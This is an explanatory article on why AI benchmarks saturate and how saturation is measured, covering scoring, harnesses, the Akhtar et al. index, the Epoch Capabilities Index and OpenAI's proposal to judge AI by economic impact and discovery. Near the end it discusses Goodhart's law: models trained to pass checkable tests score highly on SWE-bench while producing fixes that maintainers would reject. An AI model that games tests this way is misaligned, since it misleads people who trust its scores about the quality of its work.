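# Benchmark saturation in AI, and economic impact and new discoveries as measures of capability

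## What AI benchmarks are and how long recent ones lasted

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, mathematical problems or puzzles. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. These scores have become the standard way to describe progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies routinely publish a table of them when they release a new model.

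Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On a podcast by Epoch AI, a research institute that builds and tracks benchmarks, the host said that most new benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two. Some people in the field have responded by proposing to judge advanced AI by its effect on the economy or by whether it discovers things that nobody knew. How far test scores fall short depends partly on what the test contains.

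### The parts of a benchmark

Here is an invented question, much easier than those in current use: "A 0.10-molar solution of a weak acid has a pH of 3.0. Is the acid's dissociation constant roughly (A) 10⁻³, (B) 10⁻⁴, (C) 10⁻⁵ or (D) 10⁻⁶?"

This is one task, and a benchmark may have anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands. The reference answer is C, because a pH of 3 means 0.001 moles of hydrogen ions per litre, and 0.001 squared, divided by 0.10, is about 10⁻⁵. Someone has to write and check that answer, since a model that answers every question correctly will still lose marks if the answer key is wrong. Checking GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took a lot of work. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, describes many experts reviewing each question and trying questions from other fields, which also showed that the chemistry problems were hard for physicists.

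A language model answers a test question with a few paragraphs of working, and a grader has to find the answer in them. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a text-matching pattern that picks out the letter in multiple-choice tests, and a second language model that checks whether a free-form answer is equivalent to the reference answer. The second method is useful because, without the four options, one model might answer the acid question with "0.00001" and another with "1.0 × 10⁻⁵", and a plain comparison of characters would fail one of them. Humans can also grade answers. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, notes that their time used to be far too expensive for tests with a thousand questions, but that it could make sense for newer demonstrations in which a single output costs tens of thousands of dollars to produce.

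The metric turns graded answers into a score. For the acid question it would be accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and blind guessing would score about 25% rather than zero. Other metrics are harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped at 100%. If the human needs 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets 1%. A model that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the human would score 25%, which could be misread as finishing only a quarter of the levels.

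That formula needs a human baseline, and the score depends on which people set it. ARC Prize uses the second-best of ten first-time players on each game, leaving out the best as a possible outlier. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 therefore means the level of a quick newcomer, not of an average person or a practised player. On the acid question, chemists and passers-by would set very different baselines, and a headline about beating humans could refer to either.

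The harness is the software around the model during the test, which supplies instructions and tools and controls what the model can remember. It hardly matters for a single chemistry question, but in a game of several hundred moves it can matter more than the choice of model. In ARC Prize's official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI then ran it with two general settings of its own interface and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. One setting kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI claims a tripling in its own account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8. The two scores are therefore probably not a direct before-and-after comparison, though the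 effect is large either way.

François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that testers can fairly use general settings open to every customer if they report the settings and the cost, but not a harness built with knowledge of the benchmark. An experiment with Duke University offers some evidence for this distinction. With a hand-crafted harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

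A leaderboard ranks benchmark results. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, because a developer can often get a better score by spending more on computing. A leaderboard may mix scores its operator measured with scores developers reported themselves. ARC Prize keeps the self-reported scores on a separate community list.

### Who uses the scores

Benchmarks are most commonly used to compare models. People want to know quickly whether a new model is better than the old one, and Adamczewski expects benchmarks to survive for that reason alone, whatever their flaws. Businesses and consumers choose products partly by their benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to raise them. The blog post *scattered thoughts evals* describes a benchmark as "a way to organize a complaint about the capabilities of current models". Someone turns a weakness into a test,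 developers try to improve their models' scores on it, and customers look at the results.

Burnham argues that rising benchmark scores also helped persuade investors to put very large sums into AI, and that these investors were right to take the scores seriously even when they misjudged what a given score meant.

Safety researchers use the scores differently, to get warning of abilities that could be dangerous. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evaluations of abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, carried out by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They conclude that these abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A saturated test is a serious problem for safety researchers because a model with a top score might be slightly or vastly more capable than the test can measure.

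### Seven benchmarks and their lifetimes

The seven benchmarks below include most of the tests that have dominated announcements since 2020. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond is the most strictly vetted part of GPQA. SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from software projects. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static visual pattern puzzles, and its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games.

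The early scores come from the launch papers and announcements, and MMLU's later score comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). An asterisk marks a row where the tasks or harness changed, or may have changed, between the two dates.

| Benchmark | Launch | Score at launch | Later score, or end of use | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | 86% (GPT-4, March 2023) | 30 |
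| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | saturated, in Burnham's judgment (winter 2025) | about 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% (GPT-4o) | OpenAI rejects it as a measure of coding ability (February 2026) | 18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | on Artificial Analysis' legacy list (by October 2026) | at most 21 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 16 |
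| FrontierMath Tier 4* | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3* | March 2026 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 6 |

FrontierMath Tier 4 began with 50 problems, but Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43 in June 2026. The 97.6% score that Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* repeats for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is from the corrected version, while the earlier 5% is from the original. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable, but a difference of seven problems is far too small to explain the increase.

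Differences between harnesses make ARC-AGI-3 scores hard to compare. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% score from a run costing $26,000 in the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The official harness in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, so part of the rise since spring may come from the setup. Entrepreneur gives Astra's score as 99.9%, a figure from a second ARC Prize harness with memory features that OpenAI designed. The gap between that figure and the launch score of 0.37% therefore reflects differences in both models and software.

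Even with those allowances, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The same article reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, so some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 may be specific to ARC Prize's style of puzzle.

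The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it appears for a general rule that benchmark lifetimes are shrinking. The rows end in different events. One ends with a testing firm retiring a benchmark, another with a developer's verdict, and ARC-AGI-3 had not reached its maximum in the Standard harness. The seven tests are also a selected group, because they are all famous, and benchmarks that models solved at once seldom became famous. The table does show that models can improve quickly even on tests where they scored near zero at launch. Since 2025, they have gone from under 5% to over 90% on two demanding tests in less than a year and a half.

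GPQA took longer to saturate than its starting score would suggest. Burnham points out that its makers finished it before there were "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI introduced that approach with o1, models immediately saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests. GPQA scores also jumped, but they still had room to improve for roughly another year.

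A benchmark's name can also stay in use after its tasks change, so results reported under one name in different years may come from different tests. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to its legacy section, while its main index included an entry called HLE-Diamond. The main index also included version 4.0 of the coding test Terminal-Bench, and version 2.1 had been retired.

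### Pachocki's proposal

In August 2025, AI models had just performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. OpenAI had long discussed this result as a milestone. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that month in its podcast episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025) that "these pointwise measures are less adequate" and that attention was turning to AI's impact in the world.

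His first reason was that models had reached human level on many standardised tests, and once a system performs among the top competitors in a very hard contest, a test of that kind has little left to measure. His second was that developers had learned to train for particular abilities. A model can now be disproportionately good at mathematics compared with writing, for example, so its mathematics score is a weaker guide to its other abilities than it was in the days of GPT-3. He wanted to look instead at the usefulness of models and "especially their ability to discover new insights".

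Pachocki's colleague Szymon Sidor suggested that use of ChatGPT, though an imperfect measure, at least kept researchers from caring only about contests they had once entered themselves. Pachocki thought usage was an incomplete measure of impact because it would miss systems that use far more computing than any one customer would pay for, to produce technology that benefits many people. He expected this to begin fairly soon and called it a very important future measure of progress.

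The economic side of the proposal became explicit in September, when Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, appeared on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). An interviewer remarked that some scores at the launch of GPT-5 had risen only from 98% to 99%. One of the two guests replied that the tests of the last few years were "pretty close to saturated", and that the next milestones would involve "actual discovery and actual movement on things that are economically relevant". The published transcript attributes the reply to Chen, but the speaker may have been Pachocki, because the transcript has no label for him and puts some of the guests' remarks under "Interviewer". The reply matches what Pachocki had said in August, and neither guest objected to it.

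The diagnosis was too strong if applied to every test that existed in September 2025. FrontierMath Tier 4 was then two months old, and the best score at its launch had been about 5%. But the speaker was talking about established tests, and within a year FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated too. OpenAI, which was proposing the change, sells the models being judged. It was also already aiming to build an automated researcher, so counting discoveries would measure what it hoped to produce. The idea shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it matters who would do the measuring.

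The proposal makes two claims that should be judged separately. One is that economic impact is a good measure of advanced AI, and the other is that new discoveries are. A system that processes insurance claims cheaply could change costs across a whole industry without discovering anything new, and a proof of an old conjecture might be a great discovery with no economic effect for decades. The saturation of existing benchmarks doesn't establish either claim, because the replacements could be worse.

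## What saturation means and how it is measured

People call a benchmark saturated for at least four reasons: models have reached the human score, they have come close to the ceiling (the highest score possible in practice), the test no longer separates the best models from one another, or models have mastered the skill its makers wanted to measure. These often happen at around the same time, but any of them can happen without the others.

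Suppose people average 70% on a test with several thousand questions, and the three best models score 75%, 83% and 91%. All three have passed the human level, but the test still ranks them clearly. The human level also depends on which people took the test. ARC Prize, for example, based its human level for ARC-AGI-3 on quick first-time players. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, leave human scores out of their definition of saturation because good human baselines often don't exist and models that have passed one may still differ measurably.

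A score near the ceiling isn't enough to show that a benchmark is saturated either. On a test with 10,000 questions, models that score 99% and 98% differ by 100 questions. That is nearly six times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The weaker model also makes twice as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal to someone who uses it thousands of times a day. Conversely, a small test may be unable to distinguish the best models even when they all score around 30%.

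Mastery is the hardest of the four to establish, because a test contains only a sample of the skill. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a score of zero seldom means complete inability, and a score of 100% seldom means total mastery. Akhtar and colleagues therefore regard saturation as neutral. Top models converging near a benchmark's ceiling is good news if the benchmark measures the skill well, because the models can do the task, but if it measures the skill badly, the same scores can hide weaknesses that nobody has tested. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in the slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call saturation on a test with known validity problems the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that they have settled a question about what AI can do. Their concern is partly that regulators may rely on fixed lists of benchmarks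 that they can't update as quickly as the tests become outdated.

### The definition of Akhtar and colleagues

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The slides give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example. A saturated benchmark needs harder questions or a replacement, but a stagnated one may become useful again with the same questions if someone finds a better way to build models.

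The two conditions are hard to check. If five models score within two points of each other at 60% on a leaderboard, the cause could be a shared weakness in the models, too few questions, or faulty questions that put the real ceiling at about 62%. Akhtar and colleagues concede that reliable estimates of noise and ceilings are rarely available, which makes it harder to tell saturation from stagnation in practice.

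The measure is designed so that anyone can compute it from a public leaderboard, without an outside estimate of the best possible score. It starts with the scores of the top five models, from the best, s₁, to the fifth-best, s₅. Most leaderboards in the study had about five to seven recent and highly capable models. Using fewer than five makes the estimates unstable, and using more starts to include models no longer close to the best.

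The next step is to estimate how large a gap chance could produce. For a score s, written as a fraction, they use the standard error

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

where n is the number of questions and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 1 this is the textbook formula for the uncertainty of a percentage. The uncertainty here is mostly about other questions that the test could have contained. On one fixed set of 400 questions, a model's score is simply a count, apart from any randomness in its answers. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes how the US standards agency separates these two quantities. It calls the score on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and the expected score on similar questions "generalized accuracy", and the two need different calculations.

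Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 by default, so the formula uses the square root of the number of questions. A test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20, and a test with 10,000 as if it had 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If the formula used the actual counts, the largest tests would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever look saturated. The value of 0.5 is a practical compromise that statistical theory doesn't single out.

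They then combine the standard errors of the best and fifth-best scores, divide the gap between those scores by the result, and convert the ratio to an index between 0 and 1:

SE of the gap = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

If all five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). Although S ranges from 0 to 1, it isn't the probability that a benchmark is saturated.

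### A worked example

If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%, the first score contributes 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and the second 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, which add up to 0.1792. With the default setting, we divide this sum by 20 and take the square root, which gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. The gap between the scores is 4 points, so R is about 0.42 and S is about 0.84, which puts the benchmark in the high bin.

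With α = 1, we divide by 400 instead, which changes the result completely. The table also includes α = 0, which treats every test as if it had one question.

| α | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 42.3 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9.5 points | 0.42 | 0.84 | high |
| 1 | 400 | 2.1 points | 1.89 | 0.03 | low |

The benchmark in the last row has "low" saturation on this index, even though a conventional 95% test couldn't separate its best model from its fifth-best. That test requires R to exceed 1.96, which here means a gap of about 4.15 points, and the two models are only 4 points apart. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an S of about 0.02, near the bottom of the low bin, so most of that bin covers gaps too small to pass the test. The high bin begins only once R has fallen to about 0.6.

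The example also explains an odd pattern in the sensitivity analysis, where Akhtar and colleagues recomputed the index with other settings. When they raised α from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin, but the rank correlation between the two settings was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The change multiplies R² by the square root of the number of questions, which is 20 in the example. This lowers every benchmark's S, so many benchmarks cross the fixed boundaries between bins even though most keep roughly their place in the ranking. The order changes somewhat because S drops more steeply for larger tests.

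With α = 0, the correlation with the default was 0.88, and 23.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% stayed in the same bin. Akhtar and colleagues say that most of the benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring bin, though the invented benchmark above falls by two. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how close their top models' scores are, but the label on any one benchmark depends heavily on α.

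The formula has no separate term for the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for it. A stagnated benchmark can therefore get a higher "saturation" index than one whose models are near the ceiling. If we change the top scores in the example to 32% and 28%, the gap is still 4 points, but S rises from 0.84 to 0.93, because standard errors are larger for scores nearer 50% and the same gap counts for less. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a tight cluster of low scores doesn't mean models have solved the task, so anyone who uses the index to find exhausted tests also has to look at the scores.

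The standard error is also calculated as if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, although models often miss the same questions. In the example, the better model answers 368 questions correctly and the weaker one 352. If the better model got everything right that the weaker one did, plus 16 more, all their disagreements would favour the better model, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. If they instead disagreed on 80 questions, with the better model right on 48 and the weaker one right on 32, the lead wouldn't pass a 95% test. These cases look the same on a leaderboard that lists only total scores, so it may make two models look more alike than their individual answers would.

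### How common saturation is

To find out how widespread the problem is, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 documents, such as technical reports, that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks mentioned in them. They kept only text-based benchmarks with clear scoring and usable leaderboards, and those taken from the developers' documents had to appear in at least five. They also searched for widely cited benchmarks and added some to fill gaps, for example in multilingual testing, which brought the final set to 60.

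Of these, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. So on the default setting, the top models scored close together on nearly half of the benchmarks. The number would be smaller with α = 1, which lowers S for every benchmark, and some of the 29 may have stagnated. The sample may also contain too many popular benchmarks, and public leaderboards often leave out new models. I therefore read the result as good evidence that the problem is widespread, but weak evidence for any exact percentage.

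Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The share rose from 42.9% among those released within the previous 24 months to 54.5% among those older than 60 months, and the average S was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, although age was one of the more consistent predictors in a regression that also included design features such as test size. The figure for the youngest group seems more important to me than the trend, because it means that about four in ten of those benchmarks were saturated before they were two years old.

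### The S-curve and a test's useful life

A leaderboard shows whether the top models are close together today. To work out how long a test will last, we also need to know how its scores change as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a simple model of this, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together. It gives each AI model a single number for its capability, C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope. The predicted score is

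score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (C − D)))

Benchmark score plotted against model capability forms a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models far below that level score close to 0%, and models far above it score close to 100%. The slope depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from solving almost none of them to solving almost all, so the curve is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallower curve.

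A benchmark can't distinguish between models at the flat ends of the curve. In a shorter summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues explain that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while very good and even better models both score 100%, so we can only compare models "when they're in the middle".

Comparing models across tests can help explain why scores on one test have stagnated. If five models get the same score on that test but very different scores on several others that measure similar skills, the first test is probably failing to distinguish them. If they get similar scores on all the tests, the simpler explanation is that they are about equally capable, and a new benchmark might not separate them either.

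How long does a test stay in the useful middle part? We can rearrange the formula to get the capability that goes with a given score:

slope × (C − D) = ln( score / (1 − score) )

At a score of 10% the right-hand side is ln(1/9), or about −2.197, and at 90% it is ln(9), or about +2.197. The difference is 4.39, so capability has to rise by 4.39 divided by the slope to take the score from 10% to 90%. If the capability of the best models grows steadily, the time this takes is

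useful life in years = 4.39 / (slope × yearly capability growth)

On a hypothetical test with a slope of about 0.22, scores rise from 10% to 90% over 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built on this model. Epoch AI estimates that the best AI models improved by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. They would therefore go from 10% to 90% in 2.5 years at the earlier rate and 16 months at the later one. Faster improvement alone can explain the shorter time, without any change to the test, cheating, or training on its questions.

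The formula for useful life doesn't include the difficulty, D. A harder test with the same slope becomes useful later, because scores stay near zero for longer and can't distinguish models there either. Once scores begin to rise, it lasts no longer than an easy one. A wider range of difficulty makes a test last longer, but with the same number of questions, fewer will be at the right level for any particular pair of models.

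The limits of 10% and 90% are a convention, and going from 5% to 95% would take about a third longer. On multiple-choice tests the curve starts at the score expected from random guessing, often 25%, and faulty questions can make it level off below 100%. The calculation then applies to progress between those two levels.

ARC-AGI-2 is a rough check on whether these numbers are realistic. Its best score rose from under 5% to 90.4% in 16 months. If capability grew steadily and the curve fits, the rise from 10% to 90% took 14 months or less, slightly shorter than the life of the invented test. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. At 15 index points a year, they would span roughly 15 to 45 points.

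A test also becomes worse at distinguishing models before the end of this range. Suppose the invented test has 400 questions, and we compare models using ordinary standard errors at the 95% confidence level. Two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 1.3 index points for the test to separate them. The required difference rises to about 3 points for scores around 95%, and to nearly 8 points around 99%. Those 8 points are about six months of progress at the recent rate, so the test might not register half a year's improvement between a developer's successive models.

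### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since each test covers only part of the range, Ho and colleagues combine many of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They can make up for the missing scores because the sets of tests overlap. If old models were tested on A and B, and new models on B and C, the scores on B show how the two groups compare and how much harder C is than A. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict the real scores.

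These data don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. For example, adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They also leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which would be hard to place on the scale.

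The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a version of this scale that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch AI's overview of the index lists 41 component benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be rated. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. ECI scores have no maximum and are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 is above the trend for reasoning models, though they warn that it is only one data point. The record may not last long, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2's release, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

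The speed of progress on the index is less certain than the single figures suggest. One Epoch AI analysis finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A second Epoch AI analysis finds that separate straight-line trends for these two kinds of model fit best, but several other curves also fit well, so it doesn't establish a precise growth rate. The disagreement makes little practical difference for the invented test, which would last about 17 months at 14 points a year instead of 15.

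Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range equals more than five months of progress at the recent rate, even though the score combines several tests.

Epoch AI revised its statistics in late 2026 to handle this uncertainty better. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which estimates how probable different values of each model's capability are and so allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The revision changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so its main benefit is to make clearer which differences between models are reliable.

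Perfect scores cause problems for any method of this kind. In the sigmoid model, no finite capability gives a score of exactly 100%, so a researcher may have to lower, or "clip", such scores slightly before using them. The size of the reduction can change the capability estimate. On the invented test, 99% corresponds to a capability about 21 index points above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% to about 31 points above it. Tim H (2026) criticizes the revised index for this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. How much this matters in practice depends on how much weight the fit gives to perfect scores, but it will matter more as models get more of them.

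Combining tests only raises the ceiling to the level of the hardest tests in the collection. If a model scored nearly 100% on all of them, we could tell from the index that it was very capable, but not how capable. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding tests that the best models still fail. Almost all the early scores on new tests are in the flat part near zero, and Ho and colleagues think this made their model overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Their 2025 estimates placed the hardest tests well above the level of the best models, but by September 2026 one of the tests in that data, FrontierMath Tier 4, was saturated.

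Sources also disagree about what the index measures. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and says it should capture a broad ability useful for many tasks. But Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really describe what a model can do, and that they used one because it was the simplest thing to try.

A single ability score summarizes the benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the statistical model's predictions account for about 81% of the variation in the real scores on average, and on those with more than 25 scores, about 71%. The estimates also agree closely with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. But I don't think a good fit proves that there is one underlying ability. Newer AI models are usually better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on almost any two tests will rise together, even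 if the skills they test are mostly unrelated.

Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and notes that a highly specialised model can excel in its own field but get a low general score. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would raise a model's index more than its real ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

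Even if the index does measure one ability, we should be careful with arithmetic on its scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares such scales to temperatures in Celsius, where 2 degrees isn't twice as hot as 1 degree because the scale has no true zero. Likewise, a model with an ECI of 174 isn't 16% more capable than one with 150. Epoch AI agrees that only differences between scores are meaningful, but holds that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. That depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A different S-shape could fit similar data while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others, which could make a steady trend look like an acceleration. Estimates of a test's useful life are less vulnerable to this problem because we can directly measure how long scores took to go from 10% to 90%.

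## Why benchmarks saturate quickly

Even if a benchmark has no faults, a year or two of ordinary progress can take the best models from the bottom of its useful range to the top. Real benchmarks also have faults that can make scores rise faster than ability, stop scores from rising, or hide remaining differences between models. SWE-bench Verified is a useful example of nearly all these faults because OpenAI, Anthropic, Epoch AI and METR have each examined how models get their scores on it.

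### Real gains, often in jumps

Capability sometimes grows in jumps, but the estimate of a test's useful life assumed steady growth. On the invented test with a slope of 0.22, ten extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index raise a model's score from 25% to 75%. If a new kind of model gains those ten points in one release, scores spend little time in the range where the test separates models best.

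OpenAI attributes progress mainly to growing computing power, with new algorithms discovered along the way. A test designer can allow for more computing power by extending a trend line, but can't easily allow for an algorithm that nobody outside one company has seen. Reasoning models are the clearest example. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki dates their first convincing results to mid-2023, in an internal OpenAI project called RLSlow, more than a year before such a model reached the public.

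Coding agents, models that work in a loop of reading files, running commands and correcting their own mistakes, brought another jump in scores. Much of their success depends on the harness, the software that runs the model in this loop. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 23% with one harness and 33.2% with another. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its own harness in February 2026. A benchmark can therefore saturate partly because people have learned to get more out of the same models. Anyone who uses those models with similar software benefits from the improvement too.

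Benchmark scores can rise by a large amount within months. A commenter in the forum thread *Claude Mythos system card preview* noted that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April.

FrontierMath gives some of the best evidence that such gains are real, because nearly all its problems are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists only twelve public problems, two of them from Tier 4, and reports scores on the private ones. A model couldn't have reached 97.6% on Tier 4 by memorising problems from the open internet. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI, whose model got that score, funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

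### Training for what a computer can check

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best where checking is easy and reliable, as with a mathematics problem that has a definite answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Benchmark makers look for the same kind of problem, because they have to grade thousands of answers from many models. So models improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain, even if no developer has looked at the test questions.

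The danger in this is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now usually state the law more generally, as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Programmers who do well on a bug-fixing test without ever having practised for it are probably also good at writing readable code and working out what a customer wants. If a developer trains a model to pass such tests, the model's score can rise much faster than those other skills. The score then becomes weaker evidence of those skills, though it is still a correct count of the tests the model passed.

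SWE-bench Verified is a narrow target in this sense. Brand and Denain note that the people who vetted the tasks expected an experienced engineer to need under an hour for about 90% of them, and that a separate analysis by Amazon classed 87% as bug fixes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic grader, and would have rejected many of them. This shows a gap between passing the tests and doing acceptable work. Under Goodhart's law, the gap should also widen as developers train for the tests, but a review at one date can't confirm that.

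Akhtar and colleagues interpret the somewhat higher saturation of older benchmarks as the result of repeated optimisation against a fixed target, though they concede that their analysis doesn't identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that models have had longer to improve since the older tests came out. If optimisation were the main cause, the tests that developers watch most closely should also saturate sooner. But after allowing for age, the researchers found no significant association between saturation and either a benchmark's citations or its appearances in developers' reports. This doesn't rule out optimisation, because developers could be training for whole types of task instead of particular tests. But it does mean that the case for Goodhart's law here rests more on how models are known to be trained than on the statistics.

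Invented or inflated scores seem to be a smaller problem. Epoch AI compared the GPQA results that developers reported from 2023 to 2025 with its own independent runs and found that most agreed closely. But a developer can report a score accurately and still have trained the model with the test in mind.

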